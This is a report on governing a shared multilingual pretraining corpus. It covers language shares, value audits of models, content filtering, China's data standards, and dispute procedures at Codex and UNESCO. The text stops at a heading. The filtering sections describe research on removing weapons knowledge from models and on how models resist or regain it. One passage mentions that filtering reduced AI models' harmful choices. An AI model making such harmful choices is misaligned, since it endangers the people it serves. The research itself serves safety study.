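Later passes are still worth less than earlier ones. In their formula, D different tokens seen r times are worth as much as

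D × [1 + R(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))]

new tokens, where R comes from fitting the experiments. If R were 10, 15 passes would be worth about 8.5 times as much as one pass, and 33 passes about 10.6 times. Going from a = 0.3 to equal shares would then more than double the training time spent on the smallest language and add only a quarter to its value.

The largest of these models had 805 million parameters, and the best number of passes fell as models grew. Fifteen passes may be too many for a model a hundred times larger.

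Lowering the quality threshold can work better than repeating a small, excellent set. In one test on English web text, a set drawn from roughly the top tenth of documents gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top hundredth. But that text came from a collection that others had already cleaned. Web text in small languages can be much worse, and *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the harm from upsampling to such noisy text.

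Members with large languages will want to know how much including small ones worsens a model's performance in their own. Foroutan and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40 percent English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English did not change. With a flatter mixture (*a* of about 0.3), it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. English test scores were 5.5 to 7.5 points lower with the flatter mixture, depending on the number of languages. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that, under the natural proportions, the models' English had benefited from training on related languages such as German and French. With 25 languages, though, the two mixtures gave almost identical losses on English, so the gap in test scores is hard to interpret.

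English lost little because its 40 billion tokens were guaranteed. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses 774 training runs to estimate how much more data and how much larger a model are needed to add languages without making any existing ones worse, when all get equal shares. Quadrupling the number of languages takes 2.74 times as much data and a model 1.4 times as large, which together require nearly four times the computing. Each language needs 32 percent less text than before, because training on one language also helps the model with others.

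Average loss can recover while many languages remain worse off. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, studied expanding a small model from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times the compute, the average loss over the original 50 returned to its starting level, but 32 of them were still worse off. Leaving none of them worse off took 2.32 times the compute. Their models contain sub-networks called experts, and only one expert processes each token at each layer. Using 32 experts instead of one cut the penalty for going from 12 languages to 200 by 83 percent. Much of the conflict between large and small languages therefore depends on the model's design. The governing body doesn't control that design, but it can at least insist on seeing results for every language.

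### Four ways to divide the corpus

The formula starts from existing text, but other starting points are just as defensible. Suppose the three languages in the example have 500, 100 and 200 million speakers, and that existing models work badly for 25, 25 and 150 million of them, respectively.

| Principle | Share of the largest | Share of the middle one | Share of the smallest | Passes over the smallest |
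|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that exists | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| Number of speakers | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 25 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |
| Needs of users | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | 75 |

**Text that exists** suits countries with large publishing industries, long-digitised archives and governments that publish a great deal. It also suits developers whose customers mostly use large languages. It costs little and uses every document once. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports a test of two settings on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Lowering the setting *a* from 0.7 to 0.3 improved the score for the low-resource language but worsened it for large ones, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42 (lower is better). The developers cared more about the large languages, so they did not increase the share of the small ones.

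Weighting the corpus by **number of speakers** would help languages that many people speak but few publish in. At present, the number of speakers has little effect on how many models a language has. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, having ten times as many speakers was associated with having only about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. The count shows where developers have put effort but doesn't measure the quality of the models.

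Members would still argue about whom to count. English and Swahili each have several times as many speakers if second-language speakers are included. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) raises speaker numbers to a power, as the sampling formula does with text. Members could compromise on an exponent between 0, which treats every language alike, and 1, which weights languages by population.

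**Equal shares for members** is the easiest rule for governments to accept, and it favours small states with a language of their own. It is harder to apply when members share a language. If Mexico, Argentina and Colombia all join, either Spanish gets three shares or each country gets a third of one. The rule also guarantees no share to languages without government backing. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers but isn't Nigeria's official language, so Nigeria's share could all go to English.

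Two public-spirited European projects interpreted fairness differently. Salamandra's developers doubled the text in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician and halved the computer code, but the resulting corpus was still 39 percent English. The developers of TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model, aimed to treat 34 European languages equally and changed the sampling in three phases during training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that in a small check of two low-resource languages, the model's output contained up to ten times fewer language errors than that of comparable open models.

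Setting the balance by the **needs of users** has the strongest moral case, because another billion English tokens help almost nobody, but need is also the hardest criterion to measure. Occhini and colleagues propose an index that combines 29 features of a language and its speakers, including internet infrastructure and existing AI resources. The index measures readiness, in order to find places with unused capacity, so a community with no data, little money and poor internet access may need help most and still score low.

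The last column of the table matters more than the choice between the last three principles. If 15 passes is the limit, a language with 10 billion tokens can't usefully fill more than 15 percent of this run, and all three principles give it more than that. It would need about 17 billion tokens to fill a quarter of the run. The governing body should therefore spend money on new text according to need, but set the shares with a formula that caps repetition. An existing method, UniMax, does roughly this. It gives small languages as much as the cap allows and divides the rest equally among the others, which here would mean shares of 42.5, 42.5 and 15 percent.

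Members will also want guaranteed minimums, but the cap should take precedence. If every official language were promised 1 percent of a 10-trillion-token run, the model would have to train on Swahili's 5 billion tokens 20 times. Guarantees for fifty languages would take up half the run.

### Whose values models express now

Recent audits of finished models give little reason to expect that a larger share of Swahili in the corpus will automatically make the model answer more as Swahili speakers would. Many supporters of a larger share hope for this effect.

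*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tests four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, work and the roles of men and women. The paper covers seven languages and 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Egypt and English in Kenya. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each model's answer is from the spread of people's answers.

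Asking in the local language changed the answers, but hardly brought them closer to those of the people who speak it. The distance shrank by 0.012 for Gemini and grew slightly for the other three models, by up to 0.034. It stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. (Zero isn't a realistic target. If people split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even a model that gives the majority's answer is 0.4 away.)

The models did better when asked how a person from that country would answer. GPT-5.4's distance fell by 0.073 and Gemini's by 0.075. These models can evidently predict what Egyptians or Indians think more accurately than their own answers suggest. More Egyptian text might improve those predictions without much changing the advice a model gives an Egyptian user.

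*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models wrote about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote passages in favour, passages against, and passages meant to be neutral. The study then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the prompt accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12 percent.

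These shifts had no constant direction, which makes language shares a less promising way to change values. Answers in the same language could lean one way on democracy and the other way on immigration, and the pattern didn't match known cultural differences any better than chance. Only 12 percent of the variation was systematic, and the rest came from how the researchers worded each request.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) audits the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash give to people in ten countries. The ten dilemmas include an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and an eldest child offered a job abroad while the parents are ageing. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the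 country's own values, based on the World Values Survey.

The models were on average 0.76 points more individualist than the populations. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the models were 0.43 points less individualist than the population, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated picture of Japan in the training data. The gaps were largest on questions about marriage and women's careers. When asked whether to contradict a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey scores predicted.

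The sizes of these gaps aren't reliable. On the survey item used for authority, China scores exactly 1.00 and Mexico exactly 5.00, which the paper describes as the ends of the response scale. If these were average answers, everyone surveyed in each country would have had to give the same extreme answer. The scores look more like comparisons between countries, which can't be subtracted from a judge's rating of advice. Some of the item numbers also seem to belong to other questions, which undermines the Japanese result in particular. In the survey's own questionnaire, Q75 is about confidence in universities, not women's careers, and Q45 is about respect for authority, not divorce.

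The finding that doesn't depend on the survey is more believable. All three models scored very high for encouraging personal autonomy, whatever the dilemma. But the judges were language models that may share the same outlook, and there were only ten dilemmas.

A model's country of origin is no better a guide to whose views it reflects than its language is. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from 63 demographic groups in the three countries. None of the models fitted its home country best, and the Chinese one did worst on Chinese respondents. The Chinese model was also by far the smallest, which may explain some of this. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the five groups they fitted worst. This reduced the Polish model's misfit by 16.8 percent, but the groups it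 fitted worst changed from Americans to elderly Chinese people.

All of these audits tested finished assistants, so a governing body can't use them to work out how much of a gap comes from the corpus and how much from post-training, or what share of Swahili would close it. Exact scores also make poor targets. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in framing could shift a model's score by over 20 percent of the scale, although the ranking of models held.

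The audits are more useful for choosing subjects on which to collect more local writing, such as marriage, gender and family duty. After any change in the weights, staff should check every group, not only the ones they meant to help.

### Balancing views within a language

Upsampling a language repeats whatever its text contains. If a ministry wrote a fifth of the Swahili text, training on the Swahili text 15 times also means training on the ministry's text 15 times. This could easily happen, given how much state-coordinated text Waight and colleagues found on some political subjects in CulturaX. Swahili speakers also disagree among themselves about inheritance, so giving Swahili a larger share doesn't determine whose views a model learns.

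One option is equal time, in which the committee identifies the main positions on a question and gives each the same number of tokens. For daughters' inheritance, these might be equal shares under the constitution, customary rules that keep land with sons, and the fixed shares of Islamic law. Equal time protects minorities and is easy to explain, but it lets a group gain tokens by splitting. If supporters of customary rules present themselves as two schools of thought, their share rises from a third to a half. On questions of fact, equal time would also give denial of a well-documented event as many tokens as the accurate account.

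Weighting by evidence is better for those questions. Accounts of a massacre recorded in court files, photographs and graves should get more tokens than denials of it. Choosing who judges the evidence is difficult, particularly where a government has kept researchers out. Much of the published research is also in English, so this rule can bring back the imbalance that the language shares were supposed to correct. The rule can't settle the inheritance question, though it helps with parts of it, such as what happens to widows who own no land.

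Weighting the corpus by public opinion would mean that if a survey found that 70 percent of Kenyans favoured equal inheritance, 70 percent of the relevant text would favour it too. This has democratic appeal, but it favours the majority, and governments that can shape opinion or frighten people into giving pollsters the approved answer. A national figure also hides differences between women and men, or between town and country. The assistant's answers may not even be proportionate, because an assistant that gives its most probable answer will give the majority view nearly every time.

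Each of these rules also requires labeling the text by viewpoint. Fluent readers can label a few thousand documents on one subject, but the committee would need a classifier to label billions. The classifier's labels would then determine which views count as the middle ground in the corpus.

Limiting the share of text from any one owner takes less judgement. Suppose 1 billion of the Swahili tokens are about politics, and 600 million of those come from state-owned outlets. To limit the state's share to a quarter, the committee would give its text a weight of 0.22, equivalent to 133 million tokens, and keep the other 400 million at full weight. Every article would stay in the corpus, where historians could still find it. The record of origin lists the owner of most of this text, and staff would count any copies they find on other sites towards the limit.

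Members could still disagree about plenty under an ownership limit, but they don't have to agree on a single mixture. A mixture is a list of weights, so the governing body could publish several for the same release. One might set weights in proportion to the amount of text, another might use a = 0.3 with the cap, and a third might add equal time on a short list of contested questions. A developer could choose openly among them, and critics could ask why it chose that one. Researchers could train small models on each mixture and compare them.

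The risk is that every government will ask for its own version and require domestic companies to use it. The governing body should therefore set conditions for all the published mixtures, including the limit on a single owner and a minimum for each substantial viewpoint, so that no official mixture leaves out one side of an argument. It also has to choose a default mixture. Many developers will never open the others, so the members should expect to argue about the default almost as hard as if it were the only one.

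## Deciding what to leave out

Developers can easily remove documents from the released corpus or change its mixture weights, but they can't restore documents that the release leaves out. A governing body should therefore exclude less than a cautious company would, and start with the text that nearly every country wants excluded.

Countries agree most about excluding child sexual abuse material and private data, and nearly as much about excluding text that helps people build weapons. They agree that some hateful and sexual text does harm, but disagree widely about which text does. On politics, religion and history, text that one government calls harmful may be an ordinary newspaper article elsewhere. Filters are also usually less accurate than their descriptions suggest, and exclusions do more damage when the filter is inaccurate.

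### How filters make mistakes

A blocklist removes every document that contains certain words, or more than a set number of them. It is fast and anyone can read the list, but it can't distinguish a rape threat from a survivor's testimony. A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples. It estimates the probability that each document is unwanted, and staff choose the probability above which documents are removed. A lower threshold removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text. Quality scores rate documents by their resemblance to good examples. They don't filter for harm, so fluent propaganda can score well and a badly spelt plea for help can score poorly.

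A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it removes. Its precision is the share of its removals that really were unwanted:

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of documents that are unwanted, r is the recall, and f is the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags.

Suppose 5 million of a corpus's one billion documents are unwanted, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It removes 4.75 million unwanted documents and 19.9 million harmless ones, so about four in five removals are mistakes. It also leaves 250,000 unwanted documents in the corpus. Because harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones by 199 to 1, even a small error rate among them can produce more mistaken removals than correct ones. That rate would have to fall below 0.5 percent for half of the removals to be correct.

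Now suppose the classifier wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless documents in one dialect, twice the rate for other text. Out of 10 million documents in that dialect, it removes 398,000 harmless ones instead of 199,000, and nearly nine in ten of its removals are mistakes. One filter still leaves 96 percent of the dialect's harmless text, but a corpus goes through several. After five filters with these error rates and unrelated mistakes, the dialect has lost 18 percent of its harmless text, compared with 10 percent for everything else.

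The mistakes also cluster. If all 398,000 fall among a million pages on which people swear, joke and talk about sex, the dialect loses about 40 percent of that writing. A model would then learn the dialect mostly from its more formal pages.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless documents removed. Suppose a better classifier rereads only the 24.65 million flagged documents, clears 90 percent of the harmless ones, and wrongly clears 5 percent of the unwanted ones. The two checks together then remove 4.5 million unwanted documents and 2 million harmless ones, so fewer than a third of the removals are mistakes. This assumes the second classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which it may well do if the same people labelled the examples for both.

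### Abuse material and private data

No member would vote to keep child sexual abuse material. In 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, found links to such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, and its makers withdrew it. A text corpus has less of this material, but a word filter would also remove court judgments, advice for teachers and survivors' accounts of their own lives. Human reviewers should therefore check such sources before a filter removes them.

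Members can often remove private details from a document and keep the rest. In the Kenyan land case, staff could replace the two daughters' names and leave the court's reasoning. Software finds phone and identity numbers easily because they follow patterns. Names are harder, since a program that removes every name also removes those of ministers and generals, whose conduct the public has a right to read about.

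### Text that helps build weapons

The best evidence that removing text works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of English text, with and without documents containing knowledge related to biological weapons.

A language model drew up the blocklist from 15,231 biology papers on such subjects. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In some versions, a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples then checked the flagged documents and cleared the harmless ones. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train a model.

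On a test set, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share was probably much lower on ordinary web pages. The blocklist flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, but the classifier removed only 0.94 percent when set to remove those it rated more likely hazardous than not. The blocked terms include "microcephaly", a birth defect, and "aedes albopictus", a mosquito. Used alone, the blocklist could therefore remove a health ministry's page warning pregnant women about the Zika virus.

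Even so, the filter worked. The blocklist alone lowered the average score on two tests of hazardous biology from 39.7 to 29.9 percent, where guessing would give 25. The average on four tests of general ability fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 percent. The gentler version, in which the classifier also checked the midtraining data, did almost as well on hazardous biology, with an average of 30.4 percent, and its average on general ability was 57.9 percent.

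The tests measured factual knowledge, though, and building a weapon takes much more than that. The filtered models could also use hazardous information when it was supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool.

It is less clear how long a model stays ignorant of the material left out. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, over ten times better than models with safeguards added in post-training. But in *DETER* (2026), a model of about 1 billion parameters trained without medical text caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens of medical articles. The experiments differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so a governing body can't use either figure to predict how long a large model would stay ignorant.

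*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier marked medical tokens, and the training program either ignored the model's predictions of those tokens or hid the tokens from the model. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with the marked tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about one 30th. Both methods became more effective as models grew, and the model's scores in other subjects, including biology, didn't noticeably suffer.

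Developers can also keep the text but confine its effects to a part of the model that they later remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a model for biology, arranged training so that articles labelled as biology changed only that part, and then set it to zero. This handled wrongly labelled articles better than filtering did, because what the model learned from unlabelled biology also tended to end up in the reserved part. The model was small, at 254 million parameters, and the method slowed its general learning by about 6 percent.

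Both techniques let a governing body publish labels and leave the removal to developers. This would suit hateful or political text better than weapons text, since labels in a public corpus would show people where to find the most dangerous passages. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues didn't release the documents they had filtered out. The governing body would also have to keep its weapons list secret, and a member could use that secrecy to hide the removal of something else. Reviewers from several countries should therefore be able to inspect the full list, and the public should at least see how many documents it covers in each language and subject.

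The governing body shouldn't try to replace dangerous facts with false ones. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then trained models on the rewritten papers. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

### Hateful and sexual text

The makers of C4, an English web dataset, removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. In 2021, Dodge and others found that this filter had removed about 42 percent of the documents they classed as African American English, against about 6 percent of documents in white-aligned English. That is a much larger disparity than the doubled error rate in the earlier example. The filter was also unusually likely to remove documents that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including many that were neither sexual nor offensive.

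That same year, two other groups, one led by Xu and one by Welbl, found that methods for making finished models less toxic also made them worse at handling minority dialects and text about minorities.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that interest in filtering pretraining data then declined as developers came to rely on post-training corrections. The paper also compared existing filters and found that those based on rules or classifiers always removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Several leading companies have since said that they filter out harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precisely what it removed or how much.

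Removing toxic text may also make a model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of 1 billion parameters on C4 and added between 0 and 25 percent of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several corrections and scored the toxicity of what the models wrote on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
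|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak adjustment of the model's internal state | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The base model got worse, as expected, but every correction then worked better. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has seen enough toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a correction can target it without disturbing much else. The benefit varied widely between methods, and preference training became less effective again when the share of 4chan text reached 20 percent.

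The models were small, and an automatic tool judged the toxicity. The experiment also compared almost no toxic text with a large amount of it, and ordinary web text falls somewhere in between. The result is a reason not to remove all toxic text from a corpus, but it is weak support for seeking out more to add.

Removing biology from the training data made models safer, while removing abuse made them harder to correct. This may be because, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which it can pick up almost anywhere. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more easily than the unfiltered one did. The experiment by Tice and colleagues fits less well, because filtering out discussion of AI did reduce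 harmful choices, though by much less than adding good examples did.

The safest default for a shared corpus is to exclude sites devoted to pornography or incitement, after a person has checked them, and to label the rest page by page. A blocklist of words would do particularly badly across many languages. *Madoadoa*, for example, is Swahili for spots or stains, and politicians in Kenya have used it as a slur for ethnic outsiders. A blocklist can't use the word to catch calls for people to drive their neighbours away without also removing laundry advice.

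### China's rules for training text

China is the clearest case of a state that regulates training text for political values. After it issued rules on generative AI in 2023, a committee under the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, released an approved dataset of 50 billion tokens, The Decoder reported. That would be 0.5 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus, too little to train a large model but enough to matter in midtraining. An institute that reports to the regulator has also tested a model built around Xi Jinping's political philosophy. The institute argues that an authoritative corpus ensures good answers, according to The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*.

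Two Chinese national standards in force since 1 November 2025 cover the removal of text from training data. One of them, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), requires developers to sample each source, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use that source. After collection, they must sample again and then filter everything that remains. Finally, they must check at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96 percent of them clean.

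"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content, including content that promotes terrorism, discriminates against women, invades someone's privacy, harms the national image or undermines national unity. The 5 percent limit applies to all of them together, so a newspaper with six critical articles in every hundred fails the same test as a site where six pages in a hundred promote terrorism. Developers then lose the newspaper's other 94 articles in every hundred too. A source under the limit can also fail through sampling error. If 4 percent of its content is illegal or unhealthy, it has about a one in five chance of exceeding the limit in a random sample of 100.

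Developers also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each type of discrimination. They need a separate bank of at least 500 questions that a model must answer rather than refuse, including questions on China's political system, history and heroes. A developer that has removed critical accounts of these subjects still needs text to train the model to answer, and the approved dataset is one source.

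The companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), contains some rules that a shared corpus should copy. Developers must record where each document came from and build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language. Other rules more plainly serve the state, such as the requirement that developers who use foreign text combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic text in the same training batch. The standard gives no figure for this proportion.

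The stated reason for these rules is that training data directly determine the quality and safety of a model's output. O'Brien and colleagues say much the same about biology. The standards also protect people in ways that critics of Chinese censorship would welcome, such as requiring consent for personal information and forbidding the collection of data whose owners have refused.

*CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues on cultural grounds that widely used collections of moral rules are a poor test of a model meant for China, because they reflect Western norms on subjects such as abortion, suicide and guns. It offers an alternative set of more than 250,000 rules, organised under the government's 12 core socialist values and 50 narrower ones. The set is meant for testing and aligning models, not pretraining them. Five Chinese annotators agreed with its choices 87.5 percent of the time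 on six sensitive subjects, including surrogacy and suicide.

The complaint about Western norms is reasonable, but the rules are weak evidence of what Chinese people value. Five annotators are too few to represent a country. The researchers also took their categories from the state's list, discarded rules that conflicted with it, and collected some of their material from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and Xuexi Qiangguo, the app for studying Xi's thought. A collection made this way can show what the government wants people to value, which may differ from what they actually value.

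CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the data standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. In its introduction, CSET warns that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET also doubts that the strictest requirements can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. The Decoder raises the concern that a model trained on less varied text may be less capable.

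China's newer rules for AI companions, chatbots that act like a friend or partner, raise the same issue. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a draft requiring companies to use training data that conform to the state's core values and to traditional culture. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the content companies may not generate includes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

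The experiments on filtering out weapons information make political exclusions look more dangerous. If filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents, it should be very effective at keeping a model from learning about a massacre that only a few witnesses wrote about in a small language. Nobody appears to have tested this. The model would still be fluent on everything else, so users would have no hint that something was missing.

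A shared corpus shouldn't exclude political, religious or historical text at a member's request, however the members vote. A government that wants such text removed can publish its own removal list for developers in its country to apply, and everyone else can see what is on it. Some governments will refuse to publish a list and filter in private, but the common release would still contain the text.

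The governing body must consider countries' speech laws when choosing hosts. If the release may contain only what every host's law allows, a single host with a broad law against blasphemy or insulting the state could restrict what developers worldwide receive.

### Whether to exclude state-coordinated media

Members who object to China's rules may still want to exclude text that governments have scripted. Blocking known government and news sites would not be enough, because it would remove only about 370,000 of the 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX.

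Matching documents against known scripts would find more, but the committee would need a collection of those scripts. Waight and colleagues had about 730,000 articles from China, and few other countries have anything similar. Matching would also flag criticism that quotes an official statement at length to rebut it. On some political subjects, the committee would be deleting up to a quarter of the Chinese documents, and a model trained on the rest might be unable to explain the government's position.

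Labeling a document keeps its text in the corpus and restores information about its source that is lost when the text is copied. Waight and colleagues worry that a model effectively launders propaganda by repeating the claims without their source. A label in the document's record of origin would let developers decide what to do with it. A line at the top of the text saying that it matches a government script might also teach the model whose claims these are.

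The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tried an existing method that puts a label before each training document saying whether it is toxic. When they then prompted the model for non-toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Similar labels for propaganda may work well, partly or very little, so someone should test them on a small model first.

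Offsetting means limiting the weight of scripted text and adding independent writing on the same subjects. It does not require judging whether a particular article is true, and it addresses the problem in the Llama 2 experiment, where the model had been trained on little other Chinese text. The governing body should combine offsetting with labels, and count every match it finds towards the limit on a single owner. Outright exclusion makes sense for sites that pose as independent newspapers while a government writes their articles, because their record of origin would be false.

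Offsetting is hardest in the languages that need it most. Where almost all the news is scripted, there may be too little independent writing to add, even with money to pay for it. The committee might then have to reduce the weight of all political news in that language and accept a model that knows less about the country's politics until exiled journalists, local radio stations or neighbouring countries can supply better coverage.

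## Settling disputes over contested material

Even under a rule that no government can have historical text removed, members may still disagree about whether a particular archive is genuine, whether it belongs in the next release, and how its origin should be recorded. International bodies have dealt with similar disputes over food, archives and climate science, each with a different procedure.

### Codex and the votes on hormones

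The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets food standards on behalf of two UN agencies, the FAO and WHO. For a veterinary drug, independent experts assess how much residue is safe to eat, and governments then take a proposed limit through an eight-step procedure. Under the Commission's rules, members must try to reach consensus and may vote on a standard only if that fails. Each member has one vote, and a majority of the votes cast is enough to adopt the standard. A minority can have its views included in the meeting's report.

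Codex added the consensus rule in 1999, after a bitter meeting in July 1995 over limits for five growth hormones used in beef cattle. European governments wanted to wait for a conference on the subject later that year, while the United States and others wanted to decide at the meeting. The table lists the votes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of that meeting and two 2012 votes on ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean.

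| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone the decision on beef hormones | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt the limits for beef hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone the decision on a dairy hormone | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2012 | Go ahead with a vote on ractopamine | 68 | 64 | not reported |
| 2012 | Adopt the limits for ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 |

When abstentions are counted, fewer than half of the participating countries supported either set of limits. If one country had switched sides in the final vote of 2012, the result would have been a tie.

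These narrow wins did little to settle the disputes. After losing a case at the World Trade Organization, where Codex limits carry weight, the EU accepted retaliatory tariffs rather than lift its ban on hormone-treated beef. It also kept its ban on ractopamine. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft statement by EU governments, argued that slim majorities undermine the credibility of Codex standards. It suggested suspending drafts that reach the last step without consensus, and some governments wanted any vote to require a large majority.

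Secret ballots added to the mistrust. In 1995 the European Community's observer complained that deciding by secret ballot contradicted Codex's promise of more transparency. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the EU itself asked for a secret ballot in 2012, and members agreed by 92 votes to 41.

But consensus can take decades. The dairy hormone that members postponed in 1995 was bovine somatotropin, which makes cows give more milk. Twenty years later, after a third expert assessment, it was still at the last step (DairyReporter, *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard*, 2015). The need for consensus can also discourage people from gathering evidence. In 2012 opponents of another drug, zilpaterol, argued that experts shouldn't assess it because the EU would block consensus. The assessment went ahead, and members adopted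 limits by vote in 2023. This closed the debate unless new data appear and members ask to reopen it, according to Jukes's *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2023).

### UNESCO's register of archives

UNESCO's Memory of the World register lists archives of world importance. A committee of 14 experts, who serve as individuals rather than for their governments, judges the nominations. In 2015 it accepted China's nomination of documents on the Nanjing massacre, in which Japanese troops killed Chinese civilians and prisoners in 1937 and 1938. Japan protested and withheld its 2016 UNESCO dues until December, but the documents stayed on the register.

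The next dispute concerned the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery. In 2017 an international committee nominated records under the title "Voices of the Comfort Women". A rival group from Japan and the United States nominated partly overlapping records under a title that referred to "Japanese Army Discipline". The experts deferred both and proposed talks on a joint nomination. *Unfolding the Incidental Process* (Suh, 2025) reports that the talks still hadn't begun in September 2024 and that a third mediator was negotiating the terms of a first meeting.

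UNESCO froze the register in December 2017 and spent the next few years rewriting its rules. *The Future of the MoW Programme*, a discussion paper by a group of experts, reports that one unnamed member state had threatened to withdraw its funding unless states could veto each other's nominations.

UNESCO's *General Guidelines of the Memory of the World (MoW) Programme* (2025) come close to giving states a veto over nominations. A state has 60 days to object to a nomination, or 90 if it asks for more time. If it objects on technical grounds, such as doubtful authenticity, the experts advise on how to fix the problem. A state concerned by the nomination may also object on "other grounds", which the rules don't define. If either side then asks for mediation, the experts must stop work while the two sides negotiate "without time limit". Meanwhile, the public can't read the file, and other member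 states see only its title and a short note.

Japan was the first to use these rules, objecting to two Korean nominations in 2022. One covered the Donghak peasant uprising of 1894, which Japanese troops helped put down. Suh reports that Japan asked for the removal of documents written by its officers and diplomats, and that the archive joined the register in 2023 without them. The register contains no record of the dispute. In a parallel case on the regional register, Korea removed one song about liberation from Japanese rule from a collection of 348.

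Suh chairs Korea's national committee for the programme, so this is one side's account. Japanese officials also refused to let their emails be quoted. But Suh has published the text of the objections, and the only reason given in one of them is Japan's "keen interest" in how the documents refer to it. The regional committee at first refused to recognise objections without specific grounds and let its experts continue working. It gave way after a UNESCO official told its chair that the objections were valid, then changed its rules to require clear reasons for future objections.

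### How governments edit climate summaries

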